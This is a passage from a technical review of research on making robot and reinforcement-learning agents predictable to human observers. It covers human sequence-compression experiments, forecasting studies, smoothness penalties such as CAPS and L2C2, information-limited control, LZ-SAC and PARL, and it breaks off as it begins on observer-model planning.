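The length of the shortest description of a sequence in a small artificial language did predict performance. The language has an instruction to stay on the same tone, an instruction to switch to the other one, and a way to repeat instructions, including repeats inside repeats. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to the length, and each repetition adds an amount for the digits in the number of repeats. The four sequences of equal runs each have a length of 6, because each needs two instructions and two digits, and the hardest sequence has a length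 of 23. Across the ten sequences, the correlation between this length and people's performance on the swapped tones, a score that combines speed and errors, was 0.98.

Description length mattered less for shorter sequences. For 16 tones, each extra unit worsened the performance score by 52 milliseconds, after allowing for how unusual the wrong tone was. The effect was 24 milliseconds for 12 tones, 11 for eight, and 1 for six, which was not statistically significant. Planton and colleagues suggest that people can store about six tones without compressing them. With short sequences, the rarity of the wrong step mattered more. For example, a strict alternation never repeats a tone, so listeners notice when one is repeated.

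A robot that repeats a cycle of six movements may be easy to follow whatever the pattern, but a longer cycle would need a pattern that people can condense. People watching robots may also do worse than people listening to tones. Planton and colleagues presented the same eight-item sequences as tones and as coloured patches on a screen. People missed 11% of the errors in the tones and 22% in the patches, and the complexity of the sequence had a larger effect with the patches.

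### Which compression measure fits people best

Planton and colleagues also compared their language with other measures of complexity, using 88 sequences of 6 to 16 tones. For each measure, they fitted a statistical model of people's performance and scored it by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra variables. The table shows the gap between each model's score and the best one. Smaller gaps are better, and a gap above 10 usually counts as strong evidence against a model. The models in the last column also use the rarity of the wrong step as a predictor.

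| Measure | What it is based on | Gap to the best model | Gap with rarity included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, runs kept whole | shortest description that never splits a run of identical tones | 10 | 0 |
| Description length | shortest description in the language | 60 | 34 |
| Change complexity | average amount of change over all parts of the sequence | 190 | 161 |
| Subsymmetries | number of symmetric parts | 300 | 249 |
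| Entropy of pairs | uncertainty of neighbouring tones | 307 | 292 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | number of new strings found in one scan | 436 | 302 |
| Chunk complexity | number and length of runs | 450 | 299 |

Lempel-Ziv complexity did badly, but this result does not apply directly to LZ4, the Lempel-Ziv compression program that Saanum and colleagues used to score actions. The version tested here scans a sequence once and counts the new strings. It counts eight in a sequence of two low tones and two high tones repeated four times, which makes the sequence one of the least compressible by this measure, though people found it among the easiest. LZ4 handles immediate repeats much better because it can copy them with a single instruction.

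LZ4 still differs from people in the patterns it can use. It copies only exact repeats, so it saves no space when a pattern returns with the low and high tones swapped. The language of Planton and colleagues describes that kind of return about as briefly as an exact repeat, so the sequence could be easy for a person to predict but hard for LZ4 to compress. With a long recording the opposite can also happen, as with the random-number generator.

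People did not always use the shortest description. Planton and colleagues found that people had more trouble than predicted with the sequence ABBAABABBAAB, where A is one tone and B the other. Its shortest description cuts it into AB, BA, AB and so on, which splits the pairs AA and BB. People seem to group identical tones first, then look for repeats among the groups. When the researchers allowed only descriptions that keep the groups whole, the predictions fit better, as the first row of the table shows.

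This comparison may be biased, because Planton and colleagues chose the sequences of 12 and 16 tones themselves, to cover a wide range of complexity in their own language. They acknowledge that another set might have favoured another measure. But they also tested every sequence of six tones, and every sequence of eight with equal numbers of each tone, and their measures outperformed the others there too.

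It is unclear how far these results apply to agents. The participants listened for errors in a sequence of tones they had already heard many times, and did not have to say which tone came next. The tones also did not depend on anything outside the sequence, whereas an agent's actions depend on its situation and rarely repeat exactly. Both differences made the listeners' task easier than that of a person watching a learned agent. However, an agent's surroundings may give the watcher clues that a sequence of tones does not.

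### Forecasting the next five actions

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, asked people to predict what agents would do. The agents moved in a grid with walls and coloured blocks and had six possible actions, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time. The researchers wrote ten scripts for the agents' behaviour. Some were patrols, such as walking left until a wall and then right until a wall. Others had a goal, such as finding a green block and carrying it to an empty corner. Ten people acted out the scripts as they understood them, without seeing the code.

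Another 25 people forecast what these ten would do. Each forecaster first watched three trajectories by a player to become familiar with the game, then saw 20 steps of a new trajectory by the same player and forecast the next five actions. A further study used the same procedure but replaced the human players with the scripts.

Jha and colleagues compared their own program, ROTE, with the forecasters. ROTE uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could explain the observed steps, and gives more weight to those that fit better. Each candidate program predicts one action per step, and ROTE allows a small chance that the agent does something else. If that chance is 10%, each additional wrong prediction makes a candidate 45 times less probable. ROTE then combines the most probable candidates to forecast the next action.

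ROTE's best configuration was right about 52% of the time for the scripts and 33% for the people who acted them out when it forecast several steps ahead. On the scripts, Jha and colleagues found no significant difference between ROTE and the human forecasters ($p = 0.31$ for one step and $p = 0.17$ for several). They also report that ROTE matched people at forecasting the human players. But with only 25 forecasters, a fairly large difference could go undetected, and ROTE forecast up to ten steps ahead while people forecast five. ROTE's figures are therefore only a rough guide to how well people did. An ideal observer who knew a script would have made no mistakes on it, because the scripts follow fixed rules.

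To see whether ROTE simply exploited repetition, Jha and colleagues measured how often each agent returned to a state or repeated an action. The correlation with ROTE's accuracy was 0.30 for states and 0.06 for actions. They call both extremely low, which is fair for actions, but 0.30 is better described as weak, since it corresponds to about 9% of the variation in accuracy. These correlations are for ROTE and might be different for the human forecasters.

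When the agents were human players, ROTE predicted their actions better than human forecasters did on some repetitive tasks, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down" and walking in an L shape. The forecasters did much better than ROTE on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. They also did better on a clockwise patrol of the grid, which is about as repetitive as the L shape, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Jha and colleagues write that the distinction between goals and repetition does not explain all the differences.

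The advantage on tasks with goals matters for the proxy measures because they may underestimate how predictable an agent is to someone who knows its goal. If an agent collects pink blocks, for example, its actions may compress badly even though someone who has worked out that goal can predict most of them.

People look for goals in an agent's behavior even when this may mislead them. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, interviewed nine people who watched a program learn by trial and error to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Observers attributed goals to it, such as reaching the exit "as safely as possible", although safety was not part of its reward. One thought it was following a system of moves down and to the right. A second study, in which 34 people watched two simulated robots learn, found the same broad kinds of inference. An observer who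 thinks an agent prefers safe routes will predict wrongly wherever the safe route differs from the rewarded one. These studies collected people's interpretations, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

The players and scripts in the study by Jha and colleagues also had an advantage over many learned agents, because someone could describe each behaviour in a sentence. The behaviour of a neural network trained on reward need not be so easy to describe. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Planton and colleagues calculated the smoothness or compressibility of a learned policy's actions and then had people forecast that policy. Their results make some measures look more plausible than others as guides to human forecasting, but they do not validate any of them for learned agents.

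### Smooth motion and ratings of naturalness

Some of the evidence on smooth motion comes from robots that hand objects to people. In one set of experiments, a robot handed over six cubes using one of two speed patterns. In the first, each joint sped up steadily, kept a constant speed and slowed down steadily. In the second, the hand followed a minimum-jerk profile, speeding up and slowing down in one smooth curve, much as a human hand does. People reacted faster to the minimum-jerk motion with both a humanoid and a typical industrial set-up. With the humanoid set-up, their reaction times to this motion also fell over the first three handovers.

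The two patterns differ in more than smoothness. The first controls the joints and the second controls the hand, so the hand probably took a different path as well. A hand on a minimum-jerk profile also starts to slow down halfway through the movement, whereas the other pattern can keep its full speed until close to the end, so the minimum-jerk profile may have given people an earlier sign that the hand was about to stop. With either pattern, people reacted faster to the humanoid set-up than to the industrial one, which the speed pattern cannot explain. The quicker reactions suggest that people anticipated the handover better, but it's unclear whether they could better predict where the cube would arrive or only when.

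Other researchers have asked people how natural a motion looks. Christen, Stevšić and Hilliges (2019), in *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a simulated robot hand to shake hands, clap hands and touch fingertips, with and without an extra reward for imitating recorded human movements. They showed 116 people 11 pairs of videos, one video from each version, and asked which looked more natural, on a scale from −2 (much more natural without imitation) to 2 (much more natural with it).

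The average was 1.44 for the hand claps, 0.26 for the handshakes and 0.07 for the fingertip touches, where most people saw no difference. The imitating policy sometimes moved unevenly when the hand started far from any recorded position. The researchers included one handshake and one hand clap of this kind. For the uneven handshake, 66% of answers favoured the version without imitation, but for the uneven clap, 79% favoured the imitation. Raters may have valued the characteristic movement that the imitating policy makes before a clap more than smoothness. Christen and colleagues chose these two examples because the unevenness was obvious and did not report a smoothness score for them, so the study cannot show how much unevenness people tolerate.

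In the user study of *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), 46 students compared pairs of ten-second clips of a simulated humanoid. One controller had learned from reward alone, and the other used a lower-level controller trained on recordings of human movement. The students rated the second as more natural in 96% of answers and the two as equal in the other 4%. On a staircase, the reward-only controller had learned to roll up the steps, which earned more reward than walking because it was faster.

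The same paper reports two proxies for naturalness, both from a task with hurdles. The humanoid trained on human movement lasted 101 steps per attempt on average, compared with 71 for the other, and carried its torso at a height of 96 cm instead of 86 cm. Because these proxies measure how long the humanoid keeps going and how upright it is, one that stood still would do well on both.

Naturalness is closer to explicability than to predictability. Raters judge a motion after they have seen it, so they don't have to forecast anything. They only compare two clips, and what happens next can't prove their answer wrong as it could a forecast. The humanoid that rolls up the stairs looks absurd, but after watching it once or twice, most people could probably predict what it will do at the next staircase.

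The measure that best matches people's ratings can also differ from the one that best predicts their performance. In the second experiment by Planton and colleagues, people rated the complexity of 12 sequences of 12 tones and later listened for wrong tones in them. Among the measures in the table, the number of symmetric parts matched the ratings best, with an absolute correlation of 0.85, but its correlation with performance was only 0.44. Description length with runs kept whole best predicted performance, and had a correlation of about 0.7 with both performance and the ratings. Planton and colleagues advise caution about this result because it rests on few sequences and trials.

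## How are controllers trained to act smoothly or regularly?

Researchers who train agents to act smoothly or regularly have mostly wanted less wear on motors, more resistance to noise or faster learning. Only Jarne Ornia and colleagues set out to make agents easier for people and other robots to predict, and they didn't test their method with people. The results are therefore rewards and proxy measures, and mainly show how much reward an agent gives up to score better on those measures.

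### Penalizing changes in the action

Reinforcement learning tends to produce rough control. Xie and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The algorithm adds random noise to the agent's actions to try alternatives, some jittery sequences happen to earn high rewards, and the policy learns to reproduce them. Mysore and colleagues found that networks also seem more prone to rough control when they can send commands much faster than the machine can respond. Reinforcement learning can also make a robot's motion rougher when it already moves fairly well. In one reported case, fine-tuning a robot model this way raised its average jerk from 0.374 to 0.402, or about 7%.

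Engineers commonly encourage smooth control by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes. Mysore and colleagues object that this penalty affects the policy only indirectly. In most algorithms for continuous control, a second network, the critic, learns to estimate future reward, and training changes the policy to raise that estimate. If the estimate is poor, the policy may not learn the intended smoothness. Engineers also have to balance the penalty against the other parts of the reward by trial and error.

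Smoothness depends only on the actions that the policy computes, however, so training can improve it without the critic. Mysore and colleagues do this with Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which maximizes

$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

where $J$ is the algorithm's usual objective. The temporal penalty, with weight $\lambda_T$, compares the actions in two successive states. The spatial penalty, with weight $\lambda_S$, compares the action in a recorded state with the action in an imaginary neighbour $\bar s_t$, which is the same state plus random noise about as large as the expected sensor error. At each update, the algorithm takes some recorded steps, computes the policy's action in all three states, and adjusts the network to bring these actions closer together while still raising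 $J$.

In one small test task, the agent sees the gap between its position and a target and can close it in one step by moving exactly that far. Even without noise or complicated physics, agents trained without the penalties learned something close to bang-bang control. Suppose such an agent always moves by 1 and the target is 0.3 away. It overshoots by 0.7, steps back, is 0.3 short again, and repeats this forever. With CAPS, the agents' steps were nearly proportional to the gap. Strict alternation is rough but regular, so in this example the penalties improve smoothness more than predictability.

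Mysore and colleagues then trained agents on four simulated benchmark tasks with four algorithms, eleven agents for each combination. CAPS improved the average smoothness score in all 16 comparisons, though in some of them by less than the typical difference between agents. Its effect on reward depended on the task. On the pendulum task, where the agent must swing a rod upright and hold it there, agents trained with three of the four algorithms got less reward with CAPS because they took longer to reach the goal. For a simulated four-legged robot, CAPS raised the average reward with all four algorithms, but reward varied widely from agent to agent.

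The practical aim was to fly a small drone with four rotors. An earlier project, Neuroflight, had used elaborate rewards to get smooth control in simulation, but on the real drone the motor commands oscillated, which drained the battery and could overheat the motors. Each controller had to turn the drone at the rate a pilot commanded. The table gives the results of real flights, including those of a conventional controller (PID) that uses no learning.

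| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight, best agent | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS reduced the current by 79% and raised the tracking error by 79%. The comparison somewhat favors Neuroflight, because its figures come from its best agent, while the CAPS figures are averages over ten agents. All the agents trained with CAPS were fit to fly, but only a handful of Neuroflight's were.

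Mysore and colleagues consider a tracking error below 10 degrees per second acceptable, and they did not ask anyone to predict the drone's motion. But a pilot expects the drone to turn at the rate she commands, so the tracking error also indicates how far the drone departs from her expectation. The smoother drone had the larger tracking error, so by this measure it was less predictable.

Filtering the output of a controller trained in the usual way can make its control worse. Mysore and colleagues tried three common filters on a trained network in the small test task. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and the third made the agent lose control altogether. The network had learned how the system responds without a filter, so it overcompensated when the filter changed that response. Training with the filter in place worked on simple tasks if the agent could also see its past states,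 but it failed on the drone.

### Smoothing only where the agent goes

The spatial penalty discourages the action from changing as the state moves in any direction, including directions in which the action should change. For example, a walking robot needs to push differently once its foot touches the ground, although the states just before and after contact are almost the same. In 2022 Kobayashi proposed a narrower penalty, L2C2, which takes the neighbouring state from a small region around the current one. The size of the region matches the agent's latest step, so the penalty covers the states the agent is likely to pass through.

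In practice, L2C2 often smooths very little. In tests by Ahn and colleagues, for instance, it made the pendulum agent trained with soft actor-critic slightly rougher, with a score of 1.19 instead of 0.98. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) traces the weakness to three details of the original program and replaces each one.

The program gave closer neighbours more weight and measured distance by the largest change in any of the numbers that describe the state. With 100 such numbers, the largest change averages 99% of the maximum, so almost every neighbour counted as far away and received the lowest weight. Kobayashi and Yamanaka rescale the distance so that the average weight is ten times the lowest.

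The program also measured the difference between two action distributions on a scale that stopped at 1. Once the distributions barely overlapped, the measure hardly changed, so training had no signal where the policy was most abrupt. The new version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.

The program used to average the penalty over all the recorded steps in an update, so smooth steps counted as much as rough ones. The new version gives more weight to the worst steps, so a step with three times the average penalty has about seven times the influence of an average one.

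Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the new version on three simulated tasks with two algorithms. They trained 20 agents in each case and added noise to the sensors after training. The new version made the actions smoother in all six cases and raised the reward in all but one. Making only one of its three changes to the original program achieved little, and undoing any one of them in the new version made it clearly worse. However, on a task that rewards a four-legged robot for speed, the reward fell as the smoothing penalty grew stronger.

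They also trained a controller in simulation for a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, and gave it six velocity commands in each of ten trials. With the new penalty, the joints moved more smoothly and used less energy, and the robot followed the commands about as accurately. A harder demonstration removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed. The robot fell without the penalty but kept its balance with it. This is a single demonstration, but it suggests that a smoother controller can be safer for the robot even when nobody needs to predict its movements.

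Ahn and colleagues dropped the spatial penalty. They prove that the temporal penalty also has an indirect effect on states that can lead to the same next state. If an agent can reach a state from two others, the penalty pulls the action in each of those two towards the action in the shared next state, and so pulls the two actions towards each other. Researchers had assumed that the temporal penalty does nothing about sensor noise, because it only compares states that follow one another.

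Ahn and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the actions in two states that lead to the same next state is at most twice the temporal penalty (in its squared form). If the action is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the next state's action, the penalty is 1. The actions in two states drawn at random are then the same half the time and differ by 2 otherwise, so their mean squared difference is 2, which equals the limit. The theorem helps against noise only if neighbouring states often lead to the same next states, which they hypothesise and their experiments support.

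The method also starts with no penalty and increases it steadily during training, so that the agent can find a rewarding behaviour before it has to smooth it. In tests on five simulated tasks with two algorithms each, it had the best smoothness score in nine of ten comparisons with CAPS, L2C2 and three other methods. Its average reward was higher than without smoothing in all ten, although some of the gains were tiny. For the four-legged robot Ant, trained with soft actor-critic, the method lowered the smoothness score from 2.29 to 0.56 (lower is smoother) and raised the reward from 3,656 to 4,251. With CAPS, the score was 2.26 and the reward was 3,482.

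The Ant result seems to conflict with that of Kobayashi and Yamanaka, who found that reward fell as they increased the smoothing on the same robot with the same algorithm. The gradual start may explain the difference, but the two teams also used different penalties and measures of smoothness.

Xie and colleagues, who control simulated human characters and legged robots, penalize the policy's sensitivity to its inputs by adding ten times the squared size of the action Jacobian to the training loss. They compute this sensitivity exactly and in all directions at once, whereas CAPS estimates it by trying nearby states. They used the same weight of ten in all their experiments, which avoids the tuning that a penalty in the reward usually needs.

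The price is computing time, because each round of training takes about 1.5 times as long with an ordinary network. Xie and colleagues avoid most of this with a network that computes the action as

$$a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + \hat a_t$$

Here $\hat a_t$ is the set of joint angles in a recorded motion that the character has to imitate. The network computes the table of gains $K_t$ and the offset $k_t$ from the recording alone, not the character's actual state. The Jacobian is therefore $K_t$, so the penalty takes almost no computation. Although this restricts what the policy can do, the characters learned backflips and parkour moves, and the network learned as well as or better than an ordinary one.

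Anyone who has seen the recording should also find this kind of controller fairly easy to predict, because it repeats the recorded motion and corrects deviations in proportion to their size. But that regularity comes from the recording and the form of the controller, and a smoothness penalty would not give it to an agent that has no recording to follow.

### Limiting the information an agent uses

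A car that has to stay in its lane may receive millions of bits from its camera, but it needs only a few bits about its position. This example comes from Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, who argue that agents which use fewer bits are more robust and behave more simply. Their method maximizes reward subject to a limit on information:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[I(s_{1:\infty};\, z_{1:\infty})\big] \le C$$

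where $z_t$ is the agent's internal summary of the state $s_t$, $I$ is the mutual information between the sequence of states and the sequence of summaries, and $C$ is the number of bits that the agent may use on average in a run.

Three networks work together. An encoder $\phi$ turns each state into a summary, a policy chooses the action from the summary alone, and a model $m$ predicts the next summary from the current summary and action. The agent then trains on a modified reward,

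$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\big(\log \phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t, a_t)\big)$$

in which $\lambda$ is the price of a bit. The difference in brackets shows how much the agent learned by looking. Suppose the encoder, after seeing the state, is certain of the summary. If the model had given that summary a probability of one eighth, looking was worth 3 bits, and the agent pays for 3. If the model had already been certain, the agent pays nothing.

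At each update, the algorithm trains a critic on the modified reward, then adjusts all three networks to raise the critic's estimate and reduce the number of bits used. It raises the penalty per bit, $\lambda$, when the agent uses more bits than its limit and lowers it when the agent uses less. The agent can use fewer bits by improving the model, leaving out details, or staying in situations that are easy to predict.

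Simulated driving shows the last of these effects. The agents earned reward for driving fast without colliding, and those with a tighter limit on bits overtook fewer cars. In a version where the agent had to stay in its own lane, they also kept a larger distance from the car in front. The agent used more bits per observation whenever another car was within 15 metres, and it could avoid needing those extra bits by staying more than 30 metres behind. Eysenbach and colleagues did not reward caution directly, so the caution came from the limit on bits.

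They compared their method with others on four standard control tasks and two that use images as input, and it earned the most reward for a given number of bits on almost all of them. On a simulated walking robot, with 0.3 bits per observation, it earned 3,562. A method with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, earned 1,978, and two methods that compress each observation separately earned about 530.

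The agents also coped better with faults. When Eysenbach and colleagues withheld a growing share of the observations, their agent used its model to fill the gaps and lost less reward than agents trained in other ways. Agents with a low limit on bits per observation also did better when a simulated four-legged robot became heavier or its floor more slippery. Deliberately chosen disturbances flipped the robot when it used 3 or more bits per observation, but not when it used fewer.

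Eysenbach and colleagues consider lower reward on the original task the method's main limitation and think it is unavoidable. Jarne Ornia and colleagues later ran the method on the four-legged robot and measured a reward of 5,640 with a 5-bit limit and 2,084 with a 2-bit limit. On a one-legged hopper, however, the tighter limit did slightly better.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent that uses few bits can act without observations. If it replaces every observation with its model's prediction, its expected return falls by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return possible in a run. This guarantee is weak because the possible loss already equals the highest return at $C = 2$, which an agent using 0.3 bits per observation reaches within about ten observations. The experiments with missing observations are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

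The experiments measured reward, bits and robustness, and did not involve observers. The method makes the agent's next summary predictable to a model that receives the agent's action as input. Like the entropy-rate estimate of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, it therefore does not penalize the agent for choosing at random between two actions whose results the model can predict.

### Rewarding actions that compress

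Saanum and colleagues describe their approach as a variant of this method that compresses the sequence of actions instead of observations. They wanted agents to learn faster, and argued that because movements such as running and walking are repetitive, an agent that looks for repetitive solutions should have less to search through.

Their two methods extend soft actor-critic, which pays the agent for randomness. Soft Predictable Actor-Critic (SPAC) uses the reward

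$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \phi(a_t \mid a_{t-\tau}, \ldots, a_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\phi$ is now the probability that a transformer gives to the action after seeing the previous $\tau$ actions. Lempel-Ziv Soft Actor-Critic (LZ-SAC) uses

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \ell_t\big)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the extra length that the action adds when the compression program LZ4 compresses the recent actions. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.1 in all tasks except one, where it was 0.02.

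In both formulas, the term with $\pi$ rewards randomness, as before, and the other term penalizes irregularity. The two can cancel out. For example, if an agent chooses between two actions by coin toss and the transformer gives each a probability of one half, SPAC's reward equals the ordinary reward. If the agent's choice is deterministic but the transformer gave that action a probability of only one eighth, the agent is penalized for 3 bits. The reward therefore discourages behaviour that depends on the situation in ways that past actions don't reveal, but it does not by itself discourage randomness. Saanum and colleagues removed the randomness after training by testing the deterministic version of each policy.

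During training, the algorithm randomly samples stored steps along with the actions that preceded them. In LZ-SAC, this history can cover up to 40% of the decisions in a run. The algorithm then computes the modified reward, updates the critics to predict it, and updates the policy to choose actions the critics rate more highly. In SPAC, the transformer learns to predict the agent's actions while the agent learns to be more predictable, so the reward for a given action keeps changing, unlike with LZ4.

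Saanum and colleagues compared both methods with soft actor-critic and with MIRACLE, a method that rewards the agent for taking actions it often takes, regardless of their order. They trained five agents per method for a million steps on each of eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks with simulated bodies. LZ-SAC learned faster than soft actor-critic and MIRACLE on most tasks, often ended with a higher reward, and at worst matched soft actor-critic. To test whether LZ-SAC did better only because it acted less randomly, they halved soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness, but this did not close the gap.

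SPAC had an advantage on two tasks, swinging up a two-part pendulum and making a fish swim. On the hopping, running and walking tasks, it reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's reward. Saanum and colleagues attribute the lower reward to SPAC's transformer, which restricts the agent more because it has to learn a sequence before it can reward the agent for it.

The restriction also produced SPAC's near bang-bang control, in which some joints do not move. In one walking task, the robot mostly pushed itself forward with its left leg. An observer might find this gait easy to follow after a few steps but would not have expected it from a two-legged robot. Using fewer joints leaves the transformer less to predict, and SPAC earned the most reward per bit of action entropy in five of the eight tasks, while LZ-SAC did so in the other three.

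When Saanum and colleagues added noise to the observations, LZ-SAC earned more reward than the other agents at every noise level. Under the strongest noise, however, LZ-SAC's reward fell to 28% of its noise-free level and soft actor-critic's fell to 30%, so LZ-SAC's lead there reflects its better performance without noise more than any greater resistance to noise.

The transformer and LZ4 also did well on the rhythmic tasks without observations, each continuing a run from the agent's first 15 actions. On the swimming task, however, the transformer did worse than random actions until it had 25 actions to start from. Rhythmic movements therefore need little feedback from the surroundings, at least in a simulator where nothing unexpected happens. A robot that kept up its rhythm after someone stepped in front of it would be predictable but dangerous.

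### Minimizing the entropy rate

Jarne Ornia and colleagues start from the concern that people and other robots may be unable to forecast a robot's movements, which could lead to unsafe situations. Their method, Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - k\,\bar h^\pi$$

where $\bar h^\pi$ is the entropy rate of the states that the agent passes through under its policy $\pi$, and $k$ sets how much reward to give up for a lower entropy rate.

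To use this in training, they need a cost for each step. They define the local entropy of a state $x$ as

$$l^\pi(x) = -\sum_y P_\pi(x,y)\log P_\pi(x,y)$$

where $P_\pi(x,y)$ is the probability that the agent goes from $x$ to $y$. The entropy rate is the long-run average of this quantity. But the local entropy depends on the policy, so the cost of a state would change with every update, and standard theory requires a cost that depends only on the state and the action. They therefore replace it with a surrogate,

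$$\tilde l(x,u) = -\sum_y P(x,u,y)\log P(x,u,y)$$

which is the uncertainty about the next state once the action $u$ is known. If the agent tosses a coin between two moves with certain results, the local entropy is 1 bit and the surrogate is 0. If the floor makes the robot slip to one particular square 35% of the time, whichever fixed move it makes, both are 0.93 bits.

A deterministic policy that minimizes the surrogate also minimizes the true entropy rate. Such a policy exists because the surrogate is a long-run average of a fixed cost for each state and action. The surrogate equals the true entropy rate for this policy and never exceeds it for any other, so no policy can have a lower entropy rate.

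The guarantee covers only the entropy rate. When the objective also includes reward, the policy may remain random because the surrogate doesn't penalize random choices. For example, the penalty would not make the agent in the open room settle on one of its equally short routes.

Each round of training starts by running the current policy. The algorithm uses the recorded steps to improve a model of how states follow from actions, computes the surrogate from that model, and estimates the surrogate's average over the run. A second critic learns the long-run effect of each action on the surrogate. The algorithm then updates the policy in the direction that increases reward minus $k$ times the surrogate.

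For robots with continuous movements, Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the next state follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so the logarithm of the model's squared error can serve as a surrogate for the entropy.

They call the Gaussian assumption strong because some events have several distinct outcomes. Suppose an obstacle moves one metre to the left or right with equal probability. The model predicts the middle, where the obstacle never goes, with a variance of 1. If the obstacle moves only 10 centimetres either way, the natural logarithm of the variance falls by 4.6, although the uncertainty about the obstacle's direction is still one bit.

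The training also departs from the theory in another way. Where the next state is almost certain, the logarithm of the variance becomes a huge negative number, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues penalize the variance itself. They justify this on the grounds that the logarithm rises whenever the variance does. That is true of a single step but not of an average over steps. An agent with a squared error of 1 at every step has an average of 1, while one whose squared error alternates between 0.01 and 3 has an average of about 1.5. The averages of the logarithms are 0 and −1.75, so the order is reversed, and training can favour an agent with a higher entropy rate.

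Two small tasks tested PARL in uncertain surroundings. In one, an agent has to get past a moving obstacle and can switch it off first, but doing so reduces the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95. Agents trained with PARL consistently switched it off. In the other, an agent can cross a slippery part of the floor or take a longer route that isn't slippery. PARL agents took the longer route every time, while ordinary agents crossed the slippery part. Both tasks imitate situations in which people and robots share a space, but no people took part.

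The larger tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and added PARL to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained ten agents for each setting and ran each one 50 times. The table gives the average results for the deterministic version of each policy. A lower entropy rate means the model predicted the robot's next state more accurately.

| Weight $k$ | Walker: reward | Walker: entropy rate | Ant: reward | Ant: entropy rate | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: entropy rate |
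|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

A small weight lowered the entropy rate with little or no loss of reward. At the largest weight, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Ant earned only about 40% of PPO's reward, while HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, earned 86%. Rewards varied by 1,000 or more between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

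MuJoCo is deterministic, so a perfect model would make no prediction errors. The penalty in these tasks therefore mostly reflects how hard the movement is for the network to learn, and the agents come to favor movements that the network predicts well. Plots of the robots' paths support this, since Walker and Ant kept to a tiny part of the positions and angles that PPO's agents visited.

A controller can be predictable by doing very little. At the largest weight, Ant lasted 986 steps on average and received a reward of about 1.2 per step, against 3.7 for PPO. The standard version of this task gives a reward of 1 for every step that the robot's body stays at a normal height, so most of Ant's reward probably came from not falling over. A robot that barely moves is also easy for people to predict, but it isn't doing the task.

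Jarne Ornia and colleagues also combined PARL with soft actor-critic and compared it with the method of Eysenbach and colleagues. On Ant, PARL with $k = 1$ earned a reward of 6,173 with an entropy rate of −0.70, while the other method, at 5 bits, earned 5,640 with an entropy rate of 1.92. On HalfCheetah, PARL earned 11,134 and the other method 6,004. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the comparison qualitative because the other method doesn't aim for a low entropy rate. They did not include ordinary soft actor-critic, so we can't tell from these figures how much the penalty reduced the reward. On the one-legged Hopper, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 1 reduced the reward from 2,645 to 1,557, which suggests that the loss can again be large.

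## Can an agent choose actions that show what it will do next?

Smoothness and entropy-rate penalties work the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Other methods give the agent a model of its observer. The agent uses this model to work out what the observer would infer from each possible action, then chooses actions that lead her to correctly predict what it will do next.

### Planning with a model of the observer

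As in Dragan and Srinivasa's formulas, the usual model assumes that the observer expects roughly efficient behaviour. If $c(\mathbf{a})$ is the cost of a plan $\mathbf{a}$, such as the length of a route, the probability she gives to the plan is

$$P(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(\mathbf{a})}}{\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{a}}} e^{-\beta c(\tilde{\mathbf{a}})}}$$

where the sum covers every plan that achieves the goal. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much efficiency she expects. At zero, she considers all plans equally likely, and at very high values she is certain that the agent will take the cheapest one. If $\beta$ is 1 per metre, she considers a route 2.7 times less likely for every metre that it adds.

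Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, use this model to define t-predictability. This is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first $t$ actions correctly infers all the remaining ones:

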